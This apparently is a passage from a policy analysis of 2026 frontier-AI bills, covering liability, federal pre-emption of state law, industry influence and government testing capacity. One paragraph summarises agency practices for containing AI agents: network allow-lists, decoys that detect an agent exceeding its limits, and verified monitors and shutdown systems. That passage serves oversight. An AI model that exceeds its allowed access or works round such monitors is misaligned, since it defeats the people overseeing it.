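| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers, in their safety plans; the bill sets the bar for blocking | Registered outside evaluators | Power to block covers release or use | A judge can halt the model at Commerce's request |
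| Frontier Act | The bill sets the test for suspension | Licensed outside assessors | Commerce can suspend development | Suspension, with civil or criminal penalties |
| White House Accord | Companies | Internal and external auditors | Voluntary | No legal penalty |

British MPs identified much the same missing powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the British approach. These include no statutory access to models, no independent checks on safety claims, no controls on training and internal deployment, and no power to stop a dangerous system. Filling most of the gaps would take an Act of Parliament. The committee's list starts with defining the harms and the acceptable level of risk, which company frameworks had left open since 2023.

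### Liability

None of these plans clearly offers a safe harbour, and Amodei opposes creating one. He wants the new rules to add to existing tort law, not replace it, so that victims could still sue a company that had complied with the rules.

Cantwell called for legal accountability for foreseeable harms (IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*). Negligence law already provides much of this, so a bill's effect would depend on whether it made causation or breach easier to prove. On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft meant to make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

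The unsigned framework would create new liability only for military and intelligence work, where contractors could have to pay for resulting harm if they knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented what their systems could do. But it also argues that the lack of a common hazard scale makes courts face more uncertainty about liability. Such a scale could help the hospital in the Northlake example more than any company promise would. If agencies required a safeguard by law for models like Heron 2 and Northlake left it out, the hospital could point to the breach of a public safety rule.

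### Whether federal law should displace state law

The sharpest dispute in Congress is about pre-emption, whether federal law should displace state law. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei called this "too blunt" and warned that it could leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*).

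The 2026 proposals were narrower. In June two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Part of the Senate bill under discussion in September would also have stopped states from enforcing their laws on certain AI risks.

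#### The patchwork argument

Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law would help only if it pre-empted state law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", and cites America's experience with other digital technologies.

The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois are still closely matched. A developer that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents also meets California's longer one. The audit that Illinois requires adds a cost but does not conflict with the other two states' requirements.

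The argument may soon become stronger. On 18 November Governor Newsom released recommendations under which California would set baseline standards, order emergency shutdowns and be able to cap the use of AI to improve itself (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). If New York set a different cap, a developer could not train a separate model for each state, so it would have to follow the stricter rule everywhere. A single state would then in effect set national policy.

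#### Trading working duties for weaker ones

Opponents of pre-emption worry that Congress would replace existing duties with something weaker. A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute made this case in a letter to the Senate on 16 September, published by ARI (2026). The groups asked for binding standards set by government, with a federal floor that states could exceed. In his principles, Amodei now takes the same position on state law.

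If the June draft had taken effect in January 2027, its bar on state laws would have lasted until January 2030 and could have prevented Illinois's first two years of audits. Lawsuits under older, general laws would probably have survived, because those laws do not target AI development. One example is California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law.

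Supporters of a national law can answer that the state duties are weak. No state can block a model for being dangerous, and the fines are small for companies of this size. They can add that a federal regulator with the power to stop training would be worth far more. Anthropic argued in June that pre-emption should be "surgical", and its framework would allow pre-emption only if the federal rules were at least as strict as the state rules they replaced (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

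That test is fair, but Anthropic's own draft bill may have failed it. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin thought its wording seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous deployments. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. A federal floor avoids trading away state law, but it leaves in place the patchwork Londoño described.

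### Companies that write their own regulation

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay a very dangerous idea. He argued that if rules apply only to companies that can afford large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control it. His remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a news post hostile to the plan.

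Anthropic's June framework partly answers the first complaint, because it covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. A video start-up would have no duties under it. But a newcomer competing at the frontier might well have to spend that much, and would then face the same duties as companies that had years to prepare. OpenAI, itself an incumbent, acknowledged this danger in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which asks for rules that reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law".

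A better reason to distrust rules written by incumbents is that they may be too lenient. Anthropic's draft would have made it very hard for the government to stop Anthropic. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed that regulators be able to block training whenever they found the risks unacceptable. Congress should judge a company's position by the text of the bill it offers, since its essays may describe something much stricter. Evaluators may also be too lenient. Under Anthropic's June framework, they would be rated and assigned to developers, so that a company could not choose the most lenient one.

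Court review would address Le Pogam's second complaint. In the Senate talks, negotiators discussed letting companies ask a federal judge to overturn a decision to block a model. That would be a check on officials, but the government could still act without winning a case first, which Anthropic's draft would require it to do.

Other critics think Amodei's plan asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build such systems first.

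### Whether agencies could do the job

Even people who trust officials doubt that officials know enough. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argued that the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government does, and that few people think anyone can certify a model as safe.

The government's testing capacity is a further difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan that would require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

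The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, has the same weakness. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and would allow release if the government missed its deadline. If five developers each submitted six models a year, the agency would have 30 reviews, or 900 days of work at 30 days each. That would require about two and a half teams working all year, or five if every review were extended, and each team would need experts in both hacking and biology.

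That seems manageable for a government. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told a Senate hearing that the federal government already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts, many of them in national laboratories (EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). Agencies have also shown they can write specific safeguards. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. These include giving agents access only to approved network addresses, planting decoys that reveal when an agent has exceeded its limits, and confirming that monitors and shutdown systems work before restarting (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*).

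OpenAI's July test would have fallen well short of that advice. But the agencies also defer to the company on the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable. They recommend starting or resuming a training run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

Agencies can already specify how to contain an agent, but defining a dangerous level of help with biological weapons is harder. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research twice in five months, and the unsigned framework gives agencies only six months to define every hazard level. Schuett and colleagues' approach of starting with principles under close oversight seems more realistic. It would depend less on getting the initial numbers right and more on examiners who could see a company's evidence and reject it.

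### Where the proposals stood in December

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| House draft of June | A draft |
| Frontier Act | Introduced in July, not passed |
| Senate duty-of-care bill | Talks had produced no law before the election |
| White House Accord | Signed in September, voluntary |
| Cantwell's framework | A set of principles, not a bill |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic had promised a revision |
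| American AI Security Act | Referred to two House committees |
| Unsigned framework | No named sponsor |
| Amodei's principles | An outline for legislation |
| British committee report | Published on 18 November; the government normally replies within two months |

Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce it. After the November elections, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Cantwell could replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Cruz hopes the two parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

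If every Democratic senator voted for a bill, it would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that is probably achievable. But Trump has suggested that existing powers are adequate, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

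Wiblin thinks both parties would probably support tighter export controls on China and requiring companies to prevent the theft of model weights. He is less sure about incident reporting, whistleblower protection and "kill switches" for dangerous models, but sees signs that they might win large majorities too. Congress could pass all of these and still let each company decide which models are dangerous. The plans that would give that decision to public officials probably need either Trump's signature or many more Republicans to break with him.
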